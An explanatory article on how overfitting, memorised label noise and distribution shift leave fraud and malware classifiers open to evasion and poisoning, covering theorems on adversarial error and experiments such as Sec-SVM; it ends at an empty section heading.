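# How overfitting and distribution shift make deployed classifiers vulnerable to adversarial manipulation

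## What does a deployed classifier assume about the data it will meet?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Banks use classifiers to separate fraudulent card payments from genuine ones, antivirus companies use them to detect malware, and mail providers use them to filter spam. Engineers collect past cases that people have already labelled, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. Once deployed, the rule classifies cases that nobody has labelled yet. Some of these cases come from people who profit when the classifier gets them wrong and who can change what they send. They can exploit two weaknesses of a learned rule. It may follow chance patterns in the past cases too closely (overfitting), and the new cases may differ from the old ones (distribution shift).

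### A small scorer for card payments

A classifier works on features, which are numbers that describe the payment. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, list the usual features, which describe the transaction (time, amount, contactless or manual entry), the card holder (age, country, credit limit) and the merchant (type of shop, country of the terminal). Banks often add running counts, such as the number of payments on the card in the past day, because some payments look odd only when compared with others on the same card. Each past payment also has a label, fraudulent or genuine, which an investigator assigns after talking to the card holder.

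Take an invented scorer with three features:

score = 0.2 × (amount in hundreds of euros) + 1 × (1 if the terminal is abroad, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (earlier payments on the card in the past hour)

The bank flags a payment when its score exceeds a threshold, here 2. A €40 purchase in a local shop, with no other payment that hour, scores 0.08 and goes through. A €600 purchase abroad, after two others in the same hour, scores 1.2 + 1 + 1 = 3.2, and the bank flags it. Training sets the three weights. The bank can set the threshold separately, since the scores only need to rank payments by suspicion.

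Now suppose the bank tries the scorer on 10,000 payments whose labels it knows, 20 of them fraudulent:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Genuine (9,980) | 35 | 9,945 |

The error rate is the share of wrong decisions, (35 + 5) / 10,000, or 0.4%. That sounds excellent until one considers a program that lets every payment through. It errs only on the 20 frauds, for an error rate of 0.2%, and it is useless. Four other measures describe the scorer better:

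- Recall is the share of frauds that the scorer flags: 15 / 20, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of flagged payments that really are fraud: 15 / 50, or 30%.
- The false alarm rate (also "false positive rate") is the share of genuine payments that the scorer flags: 35 / 9,980, or about 0.35%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.43.

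Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* gives an example with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. If the threshold is so high that no payment triggers an alarm, both frauds are missed and the error rate is 20%. If the threshold is low enough to catch both frauds, the error rate is still 20%, because two genuine payments also trigger alarms. The error rate weighs both mistakes equally, even though their consequences for the bank differ. A missed fraud costs the amount stolen and perhaps further thefts on the same card, while a false alarm usually requires only a phone call, though a wrongly blocked card can cost more.

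Real fraud is rare, which makes these problems more serious. Across all types of payment in the European Economic Area, fraud was around 0.002% of the total value of transactions in 2024, according to a press release from the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025). Because that figure is a share of value, it does not translate directly into a share of card transactions. Fraud still totalled €4.2 billion, up from €3.5 billion the year before.

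### Independent draws from one distribution

Each payment has features x and a label y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine. P(x, y) is the probability distribution over such pairs. The standard theory of classification assumes that the training examples and all later inputs are independent draws from the same P(x, y). Statisticians call such draws "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed.

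Lucas and Jurgovsky write that this property ensures that the rule learned in training is valid on the test data, which slightly overstates what it guarantees. Even when the assumption holds, training error, the share of training examples that the rule gets wrong, tends to understate the error on new data, because the algorithm chose the rule to make training error small. Engineers can instead test the rule on examples they kept out of training. If those examples come from the same distribution as future payments, the test error is a fair estimate of the future error.

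The generalisation gap is the difference between a classifier's error on new data and its error on the training data. In an extreme case, a program could store every training payment with its label and label all other payments genuine. Its training error would be zero, unless two identical payments carried different labels, but it would miss every new fraud that did not exactly repeat an old one.

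A classifier overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training sample, including errors, that do not hold for new data. If three of the few frauds in the sample happened to be in shoe shops, a flexible algorithm may learn to treat a purchase in a shoe shop as a sign of fraud. The problem is worse when fraud is rare, because a sample of only twenty frauds contains many such coincidences. Engineers sometimes repeat the fraud examples in the training set so that the algorithm does not ignore them, but Lucas and Jurgovsky warn that the copies add no information and may lead to overfitting.

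A wide gap between training and test error is the classical symptom of overfitting, but a model can also overfit and still have low test error. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that deep neural networks can fit essentially every training label, including wrong ones, and still classify new data well. Researchers call fitting every label exactly "interpolation", and wrong labels "label noise". An ordinary test cannot show whether such overfitting remains harmless once somebody searches for the model's mistakes.

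So the rule can fail on new data in two ways. The distribution may stay put while the rule has fitted the sample too closely, or the distribution may move, in which case even a rule that fitted the old data sensibly can be wrong. (Independence is shaky as well. Frauds tend to come in bursts within a short time, and a random split can put half a burst in the training set and half in the test set, which flatters the test.)

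### How the distribution can move

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the classifier receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after training. Three quantities help describe distribution shift: P(x), how common each kind of payment is; P(y), how common fraud is; and P(y|x), how likely a payment with given features is to be fraud.

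Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For instance, card holders buy different things in different seasons, but a payment with given features remains as suspicious as before. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured changes in P(x) in Belgian face-to-face card payments from March to May 2015. For each pair of the 92 days, they trained a random forest, a majority vote among many decision trees, to tell which day a payment came from. They used 20,000 payments from each day for training and another 5,000 from each for testing. If the forest could tell two days apart, their distributions differed. The days fell into four groups that match the calendar almost perfectly: working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and weekdays in the school holidays.

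The input distribution P(x) therefore changes every weekend, even without an attacker. Lucas and colleagues gave a fraud classifier the type of day as an extra feature, but this helped only slightly. The area under its precision-recall curve (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average over five test weeks, and it fell in two of them. They suspect that the gain might vanish with stronger features.

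Under prior shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays fixed, so fraud becomes more or less common while the payments within each class look the same. If a leak of card numbers raises the number of frauds in the example above from 20 to 100 per 10,000, and the new frauds look just like the old ones, recall stays at 75% and the false alarm rate at 0.35%. The scorer now catches 75 frauds and misses 25, up from 5. Its precision rises from 30% to about 68%, so a flagged payment is much more likely to be fraud. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explicitly notes that P(y|x) can change under prior shift too. Lucas and Jurgovsky instead define prior shift with P(y|x) held fixed, which does not fit the case where only the class proportions change.

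Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability that a payment with given features belongs to a given class. The EBA reports that strong customer authentication still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, but that manipulation of payers, in which a criminal persuades the victim to make the payment, is rising. A properly authenticated payment from the owner's device may once have been almost certainly genuine, but it no longer is if enough victims are deceived this way.

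P(y|x) depends on which features the engineers chose. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) describes a new family of malware whose feature vectors exactly match those of harmless software, which the classifier has learned to label benign. A better set of features might distinguish the two, and then the new family's arrival would not count as concept shift.

How engineers can repair a classifier depends on the type of shift. Under pure covariate shift, the old labels remain correct, so engineers can retrain with more weight on the old examples that resemble the new data. Under concept shift, some old labels are no longer correct, and retraining on them can introduce errors.

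Security papers often call all three kinds of shift "concept drift". *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), a paper on malware detection, does so openly and notes that the separate effects are hard to disentangle from a finite set of samples. This is reasonable, because a criminal who changes his method usually changes several quantities at once. If he switches to a new kind of payment, such payments become more common, which alters P(x), and more likely to be fraudulent, which alters P(y|x). The term "concept drift" in a security paper therefore does not necessarily mean that the experimenters measured a change in P(y|x).

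### What the attacker wants and knows

Data can shift with weekends and seasons regardless of the classifier, but malware authors respond to it. *Transcending Transcend* identifies their profit motive as the main cause of drift in malware. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard vocabulary for such opponents, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

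In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, he plants or alters training data so that the resulting classifier makes the errors he wants. For example, a fraudster evades a bank's classifier when he splits a large purchase to stay under a threshold. He poisons it when he gets some of his frauds recorded as genuine, so that the next version learns to accept them.

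In the taxonomy, an attacker's goal is to disrupt the service for others (an availability breakdown), make the model produce the outputs the attacker wants (an integrity violation), or extract private information about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise). Evasion is an integrity violation. Poisoning can be either an integrity violation or an availability breakdown, depending on whether the attacker wants to cause a few particular mistakes or make the model useless.

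Some attacker capabilities are much harder to get than others. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model and the source code, which would normally require some access to the defender's supply of data or software. They also list control of the inputs at the time of use. A fraudster already has much of that control because he composes the payment. He usually has query access too, meaning that he can submit an input and observe the answer.

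Knowledge runs from complete to almost none:

- With full knowledge ("white-box") the attacker has the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. Few criminals are so well informed. Researchers assume this case mainly to find out how a system holds up against the worst opponent.
- With partial knowledge ("gray-box") he might know which features the system uses, or hold data from the same distribution as the training data. Vassilev and colleagues single out knowledge of the features as important in finance and cybersecurity, where a separate step computes the features before any model runs.
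- With minimal knowledge ("black-box") he can only send queries. Some systems return a score, which tells him whether a change brought him closer to success. Others return only the final class, and this label-only setting is the more restrictive. A shopper at a till is roughly in this position, since the terminal shows "approved" or "declined" and no number.

Attackers sometimes need little knowledge to manipulate a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues recount a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

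### Natural error and adversarial error

The measures in the table above describe inputs as they happen to arrive. Evasion calls for a measure of what could happen if somebody altered them. Sanyal and colleagues define both for a classifier f:

natural error: R(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

adversarial error: R_adv(f, γ) = P[ there is a z within distance γ of x such that f(z) ≠ y ]

Natural error is the probability that the classifier f misclassifies a random input, and we can estimate it by testing f on fresh data. Adversarial error is the probability that a random input is misclassified or has a misclassified point within distance γ (gamma), the largest alteration allowed. The two errors are equal when γ = 0, and adversarial error cannot fall as γ grows. Both errors are defined over the same distribution P, so a classifier can have a large adversarial error even when the data have not drifted.

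The small scorer shows the difference. Let the fraudster change the amount of a payment by up to €100, which is worth 0.2 points. If 6 of the 15 frauds that the scorer caught had scores between 2 and 2.2, a slightly smaller purchase would have carried each of them under the threshold. The scorer misses 5 frauds in 20 as they stand, or 25%, and would miss 11 in 20, or 55%, if every fraudster made the best permitted change. (The formula also counts genuine payments that some alteration would turn into false alarms. Card holders have no reason to make such changes, so in security the figure for the malicious class is usually the one of interest.)

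The two errors can differ by much more than that. Suppose frauds differ only in one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier detects all of them except those in 50 intervals at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, each one millionth wide. Together the intervals cover 0.005% of the line, so the natural error on these frauds is 0.005%. A test on 10,000 of them would find half a mistake on average. But every point on the line is within 0.01 of an interval, so an attacker who can shift the feature by 0.01 can always reach one, and the adversarial error at γ = 0.01 is 100%. Making the intervals narrower brings the natural error closer to zero but doesn't change the adversarial error.

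Natural error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, which a random test estimates. Adversarial error depends on how many inputs lie near a mistake, and an attacker with enough knowledge of the classifier or enough queries can exploit that closeness. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that is right everywhere except exactly at its mislabelled training examples. This is the extreme case of errors confined to small pockets, and it suggests that the pockets in a real classifier might come from fitting mislabelled data.

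A single distance γ suits images better than payments. A fraudster can easily lower an amount, needs some effort to use a terminal in another country, and cannot change the age of the card's owner. Programs also have constraints, and Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks designed for continuous data such as images often produce infeasible examples when researchers apply them to network traffic. For payments and files, adversarial error is therefore better understood as the share of inputs for which some permitted alteration produces a wrong classification. A figure for this error means little without a list of the permitted alterations.

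## Why does memorising mislabelled examples create openings for an attacker?

A rule that fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, can still predict well on new data. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and it occurs in neural networks, random forests and several other methods. Statisticians long assumed that such a rule must do badly, and *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) quotes a textbook that dismisses it as "not a reasonable estimate".

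Benign overfitting does not always happen. Wen and colleagues (2023) report in *Benign Overfitting in Classification* that it can fail when labels are noisy, and *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all results on neural networks assume data with many more dimensions than examples. A bank with a few dozen features and millions of payments has far more examples than dimensions. But when benign overfitting fails, natural error rises, so an ordinary test at least reveals the problem.

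### How a rule can fit a wrong label and still predict well

To study the mechanism, Belkin and colleagues built simple rules that behave this way. One of them averages the labels of the training examples nearest to a new input, giving each example a weight that grows without limit as its distance from the input shrinks to zero. Exactly at a training example, that example's weight far exceeds all the others, so the rule reproduces its label even if the label is wrong. A short distance away, the neighbouring examples together outweigh it.

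Suppose a fraud that the bank recorded as genuine has ten correctly labelled frauds around it, all at a distance of about 1, and the classifier weights each example by 1/distance. The ten neighbours have a combined weight of about 10, so the classifier returns the wrong label only within a distance of about 0.1 of the mislabelled fraud. A ball of that radius fills a thousandth of the ball of radius 1 with three features, and one ten-billionth with ten features, so a random test will almost never land in it.

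Another of their rules joins the training examples into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and interpolates between the corners. If one corner is mislabelled, the rule errs on 1/2^d of the shape, where d is the number of dimensions. Copying the label of the nearest example would err on about 1/d of it. In ten dimensions, these fractions are 0.1% and 10%.

Under some smoothness conditions, the natural error of the weighted rule approaches the lowest error any rule could achieve as the training data grow, but each mislabelled example is still surrounded by a small "basin" where the rule is wrong. Belkin and colleagues prove that the basins' total share of inputs shrinks towards zero while the basins spread everywhere. For any distance ε, a large enough training set leaves every possible input within 2ε of a misclassified point, with probability as close to 1 as desired.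 They suggest this is why random noise rarely fools neural networks while a targeted search fools them easily.

The theorem assumes some chance of a wrong label at every point in the input space, and it does not specify how large "large enough" is.

### One wrong label per cluster

Sanyal and colleagues supply a number. Suppose the data contain K clusters, each of which fits in a ball of radius ρ (rho) and contains a single class. Together the clusters hold at least a share c₁ of all inputs, and each holds at least c₂/K. Each training label is wrong with probability η (eta), independently of the others. If the number of training examples m satisfies

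m ≥ (K / (η c₂)) × ln(K / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ against alterations of size 2ρ.

The proof is short:

1. A random training example lands in a given cluster and gets a wrong label with probability at least c₂η/K.
2. The chance that none of the m examples does so is at most (1 − c₂η/K)^m, which is less than exp(−c₂ηm/K). For the m above, this is at most δ/K.
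3. The chance that any of the K clusters lacks a mislabelled example is therefore at most K × δ/K = δ.
4. A classifier that fits all the labels is wrong at each mislabelled example. Two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart, so every input in the cluster has a misclassified point within reach.

If 100 equally likely clusters hold all the data (so c₁ = c₂ = 1), 1% of labels are wrong and the required confidence is 95%, the formula gives 100/0.01 × ln(100/0.05) = 10,000 × 7.6, or about 76,000 examples. Each cluster then has an average of 760 training examples, of which 7.6 are mislabelled. The chance that a given cluster has no mislabelled examples is e^(−7.6), or about 1 in 2,000, so the chance that this happens in any of the 100 clusters is at most about 5%. If every cluster has at least one, a classifier that memorises them has an adversarial error of 100%, though its natural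 error may be zero.

Even a smaller sample of 10,000 examples leads to an adversarial error of around 63%. At that size, each cluster contains one mislabelled point on average, and about 63% of the clusters contain at least one.

The result applies to any kind of model that fits every label. It assumes that the attacker can cross a whole cluster, and it does not show how he would find the misclassified point there. An attacker trying to evade detection benefits only from malicious examples that are labelled harmless and lie among other malicious ones. He may sometimes know where to look. For example, a fraudster whose earlier payment went through and was never reported has reason to suspect that the bank recorded it as genuine.

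### Experiments on images

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one or the other. They flipped some of the labels and trained a small network to fit the resulting labels as closely as it could. Then they attacked the network with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. They limited the change in each pixel to a quarter of its range.

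According to the conference version of the work by Sanyal and colleagues, the outcome depended on the amount of pixel noise:

- With a variance of 0.1, examples of the same digit were so alike that the network could not single out the mislabelled ones. It left them unfitted, and both natural and adversarial error stayed low.
- With a variance of 0.3, natural and adversarial error were both zero as long as the network did not memorise the wrong labels. Once it began to, adversarial error rose rapidly while natural error remained very low.
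- With a variance of 0.5, the network used chance patterns in the pixel noise to fit every wrong label. Natural error rose, and adversarial error rose more.

When Sanyal and colleagues projected the network's internal representation onto two dimensions, most of the images altered in successful attacks lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as the theorem predicts. The wrong labels also did little harm until the network fitted them. After 20 training steps, the network had learned the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and far fewer attacks succeeded than after 160 steps, when it had fitted everything.

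They then gave random labels to a growing share of the images in the full MNIST set and in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As the share grew, adversarial error rose sharply, while natural error rose much more slowly. This happened with a small network on MNIST and with three larger ones on CIFAR-10 (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19). Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, later read approximate values off the DenseNet121 curves. With 70% label noise, an attacker could cause an adversarial error of about 80% by changing each pixel by at most 0.001. With 10% label noise, the attacker needed changes of 0.004 to reach the same error, which is about one brightness level if the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1.

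Sanyal and colleagues write that classifiers are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised errors alone can explain, and that removing wrong labels is not enough to make them safe. They suspect that networks also represent their inputs badly, and they give an example in which label noise does harm only under some representations.

In this example the inputs lie on a line, in short intervals around whole numbers, and a hidden arithmetical pattern determines each interval's class. A rule that can express only such patterns must give one answer for a whole interval, so it cannot fit a stray wrong label inside one. It makes errors on the training data, but given enough examples it makes none on new data, even if an attacker can shift inputs by up to 1/4. A rule built from freely chosen intervals can put a tiny interval around each wrongly labelled example. It can achieve zero error on both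 the training data and unaltered new data, but with enough examples any such rule that fits the training data has an adversarial error of at least 10%. Some training error may therefore be a good sign when the data are noisy.

### Without the clusters

Real data may not fall into dense clusters of a single class. Paleka and Sanyal present some evidence that image data do not, and they prove a theorem that dispenses with the assumption. Choose any bounded region C of the input space, and let μ(C) be the share of inputs that fall in it. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover C. If

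m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) × ln(2N / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 against alterations of size ρ.

The quarter comes from halving twice. One of the two classes makes up at least half of the inputs in C. Some of the N balls hold so little of that class that they can be ignored, and the rest together still hold at least half of it. With m training examples, each of these remaining balls very probably contains a mislabelled one from that class. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are within ρ of each other, so the rest of the argument is the same as before.

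The covering number is a measure of how much room the data occupy for an attacker with a given reach. Let each feature run from 0 to 1, and let the attacker shift every feature by up to 0.2. A ball of radius 0.1 is then an interval of length 0.2, or a box with sides of that length, and five intervals cover each feature. With 1% of labels wrong and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees an adversarial error of at least 25% once the training set reaches the following size:

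| Features | Covering number N | Training examples required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 138,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 155 billion |

This more general theorem gives a weaker result even when the data forms clusters. For the 100 clusters above, it requires about 664,000 examples instead of 76,000, and it guarantees an adversarial error of 25% instead of 100%.

Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need more than 10^784 examples to explain the effect observed at ρ = 0.2 on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. Their formula for the covering number, (1/ρ)^d, gives 5^784, which is nearer 10^548, but both figures are far larger than the 50,000 examples with which the effect appears.

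The theorem might still explain the experiments if the images varied in only a few ways, giving them far fewer effective dimensions than pixels. Paleka and Sanyal checked this with the DenseNet121 figures. If the data had k effective dimensions, an attacker who could make changes four times as large would need 4^k times less label noise for the same success. The curves show about seven times less, so k would have to be below 2, which is not realistic for photographs.

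A better proof cannot close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. Almost all points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a classifier can fit each wrong label in a small patch that an attacker can reach from hardly any other input. They show that some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples while its adversarial error tends to zero as d grows. Memorised errors therefore need not create an opening for an attacker who can make only small changes to high-dimensional inputs.

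Real networks are vulnerable anyway, probably because of how they fit wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie on a single line in a plane. A model can fit a mislabelled point with a T-shaped region, which is narrow where it crosses the line and wide just beside it. Natural inputs never leave the line, so they almost never enter the region, but an attacker can push an input slightly off the line and into the wide part. With regions of this shape, a number of examples proportional to 1/η is enough to make a substantial share of inputs vulnerable. In payments, an input off the line would be a combination of amount, shop and time that no ordinary customer produces.

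Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but do not prove, that simple neural networks behave this way. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that, in the models it analyses, fitting the noise makes adversarial error grow very large even when the true rule is robust.

### Which wrong labels do the most harm

Both theorems assume uniform noise, meaning that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Paleka and Sanyal show that a poisoner who chooses which labels to corrupt has only a limited advantage over uniform noise. Uniform noise guarantees at least half the adversarial error that the best possible poisoning of the same share of labels can achieve, provided that the attacker facing the uniformly noisy model has twice the reach and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

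Memorising human labelling mistakes harms adversarial robustness less than memorising uniform label noise. In versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 where three people labelled each image and the majority label was used, about 9% and 40% of the labels were wrong, respectively. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit these labels completely, and trained others on uniform label noise at the same rates. The networks trained on uniform noise had higher adversarial error on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

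Their explanation is that people mislabel unusual images. They measured how much the prediction for each training image depended on having that image in the training set. The mislabelled images scored higher than average, which suggests that they had few close neighbours. An attacker can reach errors in a sparse region from only a few inputs, but the same error rate in a crowded region exposes many more. A dataset's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows where the errors are.

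### Labels from antivirus votes and chargebacks

Malware researchers usually label files with VirusTotal rather than having experts label each one. VirusTotal runs a submitted file through dozens of antivirus engines. As *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes, datasets typically count a file as malicious when the number of engines that flag it exceeds a chosen threshold. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware, shows that a higher threshold excludes a substantial portion of potentially malicious files.

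Votes work well only if the engines make different mistakes. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *AndroTruth* for malware families, which are groups of related malicious programs. They collected 8,172 Android samples from 187 families and took the family names only from experts' published analyses. Then they ran two tools that derive a family name from the engines' outputs. One was a version of AVClass, which picks the most probable name without access to the file (*RawMal-TF*, 2025). On 25.38% of the samples that both tools named, the tools agreed with each other but not with the experts.

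When Bai and colleagues trained classifiers on antivirus-derived labels and tested them against expert labels, accuracy fell to about 60%, from over 96% with expert labels. Expert labels can also be wrong. Bai and colleagues dropped four samples because the reports conflicted, including one that Kaspersky and IBM had given unrelated names.

Malware given the wrong family name is still labelled as malware, so these figures cannot be used directly as η in the theorems. *AndroTruth* also reports that some samples of Gigabud, a malware family, triggered none of the engines, while others triggered as many as 44. If a dataset builder treats files with no detections as benign, the training set will contain some Gigabud samples labelled benign and others labelled malicious. To the extent that these samples have similar features, this is the situation in the cluster theorem.

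Label noise in malware data also differs from the human mistakes in CIFAR-10. Antivirus engines can all miss the same variant, and malware authors produce variants in bulk, so wrong labels may cluster in dense regions of feature space. *LAMDA* cites experiments in which noise that depended on a sample's position in feature space reduced accuracy more than uniform noise did, even at low rates. Those experiments measured accuracy on family labels, and adversarial error might respond differently. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) flipped between 10% and 80% of a malware detector's training labels, but they also measured detection of unseen malware rather than adversarial error.

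*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) measures evasion. Its baseline classifier had an F1 of 0.9960 on ordinary files but classified 26.13% of deliberately altered malware as benign. Adding mislabelled altered malware to the training data barely changed the scores on ordinary files but made evasion much easier. Evasion became harder when the added malware was labelled correctly.

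The pattern matches the theory, but the experiment cannot confirm that memorisation caused it. All the mislabelled examples were altered malware, so the classifier may have learned a general association between the alterations and harmless files without memorising individual examples.

Wrong labels can also be deliberate. Vendors' verdicts become labels in public datasets, which other people use to train classifiers. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) traces this route for several widely used datasets and concludes that someone who can influence the verdict on a file they submit may influence what later classifiers learn. *Trust Under Siege* examines the same weakness when the attacker wants false alarms on harmless programs.

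The label on a card payment often depends on the cardholder, because the bank may learn of a fraud only when the cardholder disputes the payment. A fraud that nobody notices stays on record as genuine. The frauds most likely to escape notice are presumably small and similar to the cardholder's usual spending, and these are easy for a fraudster to imitate. Recent research on label noise in security concentrates on malware, so it is still unclear how common these errors are in payment data and how much they help fraudsters evade detection.

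Engineers can look for wrong labels before training, or stop the model from fitting them. Networks take longer to fit mislabelled examples than correct ones, and some correction methods look for examples with unusual loss, a measure of how badly the model fits each one. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) describes one such method for malware, and warns that general-purpose techniques work less well there because the features are numerous and complex. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted, but also some correctly labelled images of unusual kinds, because the model can't easily distinguish the two. A filter for wrong labels can likewise discard the first few samples of a new malware family.

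## Does a simpler model resist evasion better?

A model can overfit even when every training label is correct, and this can also help an attacker. A flexible model fits its training examples closely by changing its output sharply between them, so a small change to an input there can change the score a lot. The output of simpler models of the same kind usually changes more gradually, and in experiments attackers needed more changes to evade them. The benefit shrinks as the attacker makes more changes, and a recent test on a larger neural network showed no benefit.

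Engineers often control a model's complexity through regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. The linear support vector machine (SVM) is a simple case. Like the payment scorer, it adds up weighted features. Training picks the weights w that minimise

½ × (w₁² + … + w_d²) + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y × f(x))

Here f(x) is the score, y is +1 for malware and −1 for harmless software, and the sum runs over the training examples. The first term grows with the weights, and the second grows with every example that the model gets wrong or only barely right. A large C means weak regularisation, because training then fits a few more examples even if that requires large weights.

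Suppose two training examples of opposite classes are only 0.1 apart. To score one at +1 and the other at −1, the model's output must change by 2 over that distance, an average slope of 20. If one of the examples is unrepresentative, a strongly regularised model will probably fit it poorly and keep a gentler slope.

### How far a small change can move the output

Let g be the gradient of the loss, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as feature i increases. If an attacker adds a small alteration δ to the input x, then

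loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ₁g₁ + … + δ_d g_d

He wants the added terms to be as large as possible within his budget ε. Suppose the budget limits the total change, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|. Then

Σ δᵢgᵢ ≤ Σ |δᵢ| × |gᵢ| ≤ (largest |gᵢ|) × Σ |δᵢ| ≤ ε × (largest |gᵢ|)

He reaches this limit by spending the whole budget on the feature with the steepest slope. Other kinds of budget lead to other measures of the gradient. The last column below uses a gradient of (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1:

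| What the budget limits | Best alteration | Largest rise in loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change over all features | Change only the steepest feature | ε × largest absolute slope | 0.4 |
| Straight-line distance | Move along the gradient | ε × length of the gradient | 0.5 |
| Change in each feature separately | Change every feature by ε | ε × sum of the absolute slopes | 0.7 |

Mathematicians call each of these gradient measures the "dual norm" of the measure that limits the alteration. By Hölder's inequality, the largest rise in loss is approximately ε times the dual norm of the gradient. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses this result to connect regularisation with evasion. Strong regularisation tends to shrink the gradient, so the same ε allows a smaller rise in loss.

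The formula is exact for a linear score and approximate for a curved one. It also doesn't account for limits on individual features. A yes/no feature can change only once, so an attacker who needs a further change has to use the feature with the next-largest weight.

### Many small weights instead of a few large ones

Two hypothetical linear malware scorers both give a certain file 2.8, where a score below zero means "benign". In the first, each harmless-looking feature that the attacker adds subtracts 1.0, so three additions bring the score down to −0.2. In the second, each added feature subtracts 0.2, so the attacker needs fifteen, because fourteen bring the score only to zero.

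Resistance to evasion depends on the size of the largest weights relative to the score the attacker has to overcome, so small weights alone don't protect a classifier. If an engineer divides all of the first scorer's weights by five, each added feature subtracts only 0.2, but the file's own score also falls, from 2.8 to 0.56, and three additions are still enough.

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) applied this principle to build Sec-SVM, a linear SVM that caps how far each weight can rise above or fall below zero. Changing one yes/no feature moves a linear classifier's score by at most the largest absolute weight. If the absolute weights add up to 1, this maximum is 1 when a single feature carries all the weight and 1/d when d features share it equally.

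The SVM's usual penalty on squared weights already discourages very large weights, but Demontis and colleagues cite a proof that it is equivalent to preparing for worst-case noise that shifts all features slightly. Malware authors typically change a few features completely, and the penalty that matches this threat is on the largest weight.

Demontis and colleagues tested Sec-SVM on Drebin, an Android malware detector whose dataset contains 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. Drebin describes each app by yes/no features, such as whether it asks permission to send text messages. They trained each classifier on 30,000 apps with 10,000 of these features, set the threshold to give 1% false alarms, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier. The plain SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes per app, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level only after fifteen. The largest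 weight was about 2.5 in the plain SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. They describe the improvement as about tenfold, although fifteen changes is only 7.5 times as many as two.

Sec-SVM detected only slightly less unaltered malware than the plain SVM, and it forced the attacker to make harder changes. The most effective changes against Sec-SVM were mostly removals of features that many malicious apps have, whereas those against the plain SVM were mostly additions of features that few malicious apps have. Malware authors can usually add unused code or an extra permission safely, but removing a feature can break the program.

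Sec-SVM is in one sense the more complicated model, because it spreads its decision over many features, some of them redundant. A classifier that relies on a few telling features is easy to describe and takes little storage, but an attacker can defeat it by changing those features. A simpler model therefore resists evasion better only if "simpler" means that it responds smoothly and moderately to changes in its input. Using fewer features can make evasion easier.

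An attacker who can make enough changes still evades detection. After many alterations to imitate harmless apps, the malware's feature vectors looked almost the same as those of real ones, and no choice of weights can separate identical vectors. Demontis and colleagues attribute this failure to the features and recommend ones that are harder to manipulate. They tried this by training Sec-SVM only on features from the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, because an attacker can't easily remove those features. The resulting classifier was significantly worse at detecting unaltered malware.

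### Pairs of models with weak and strong regularisation

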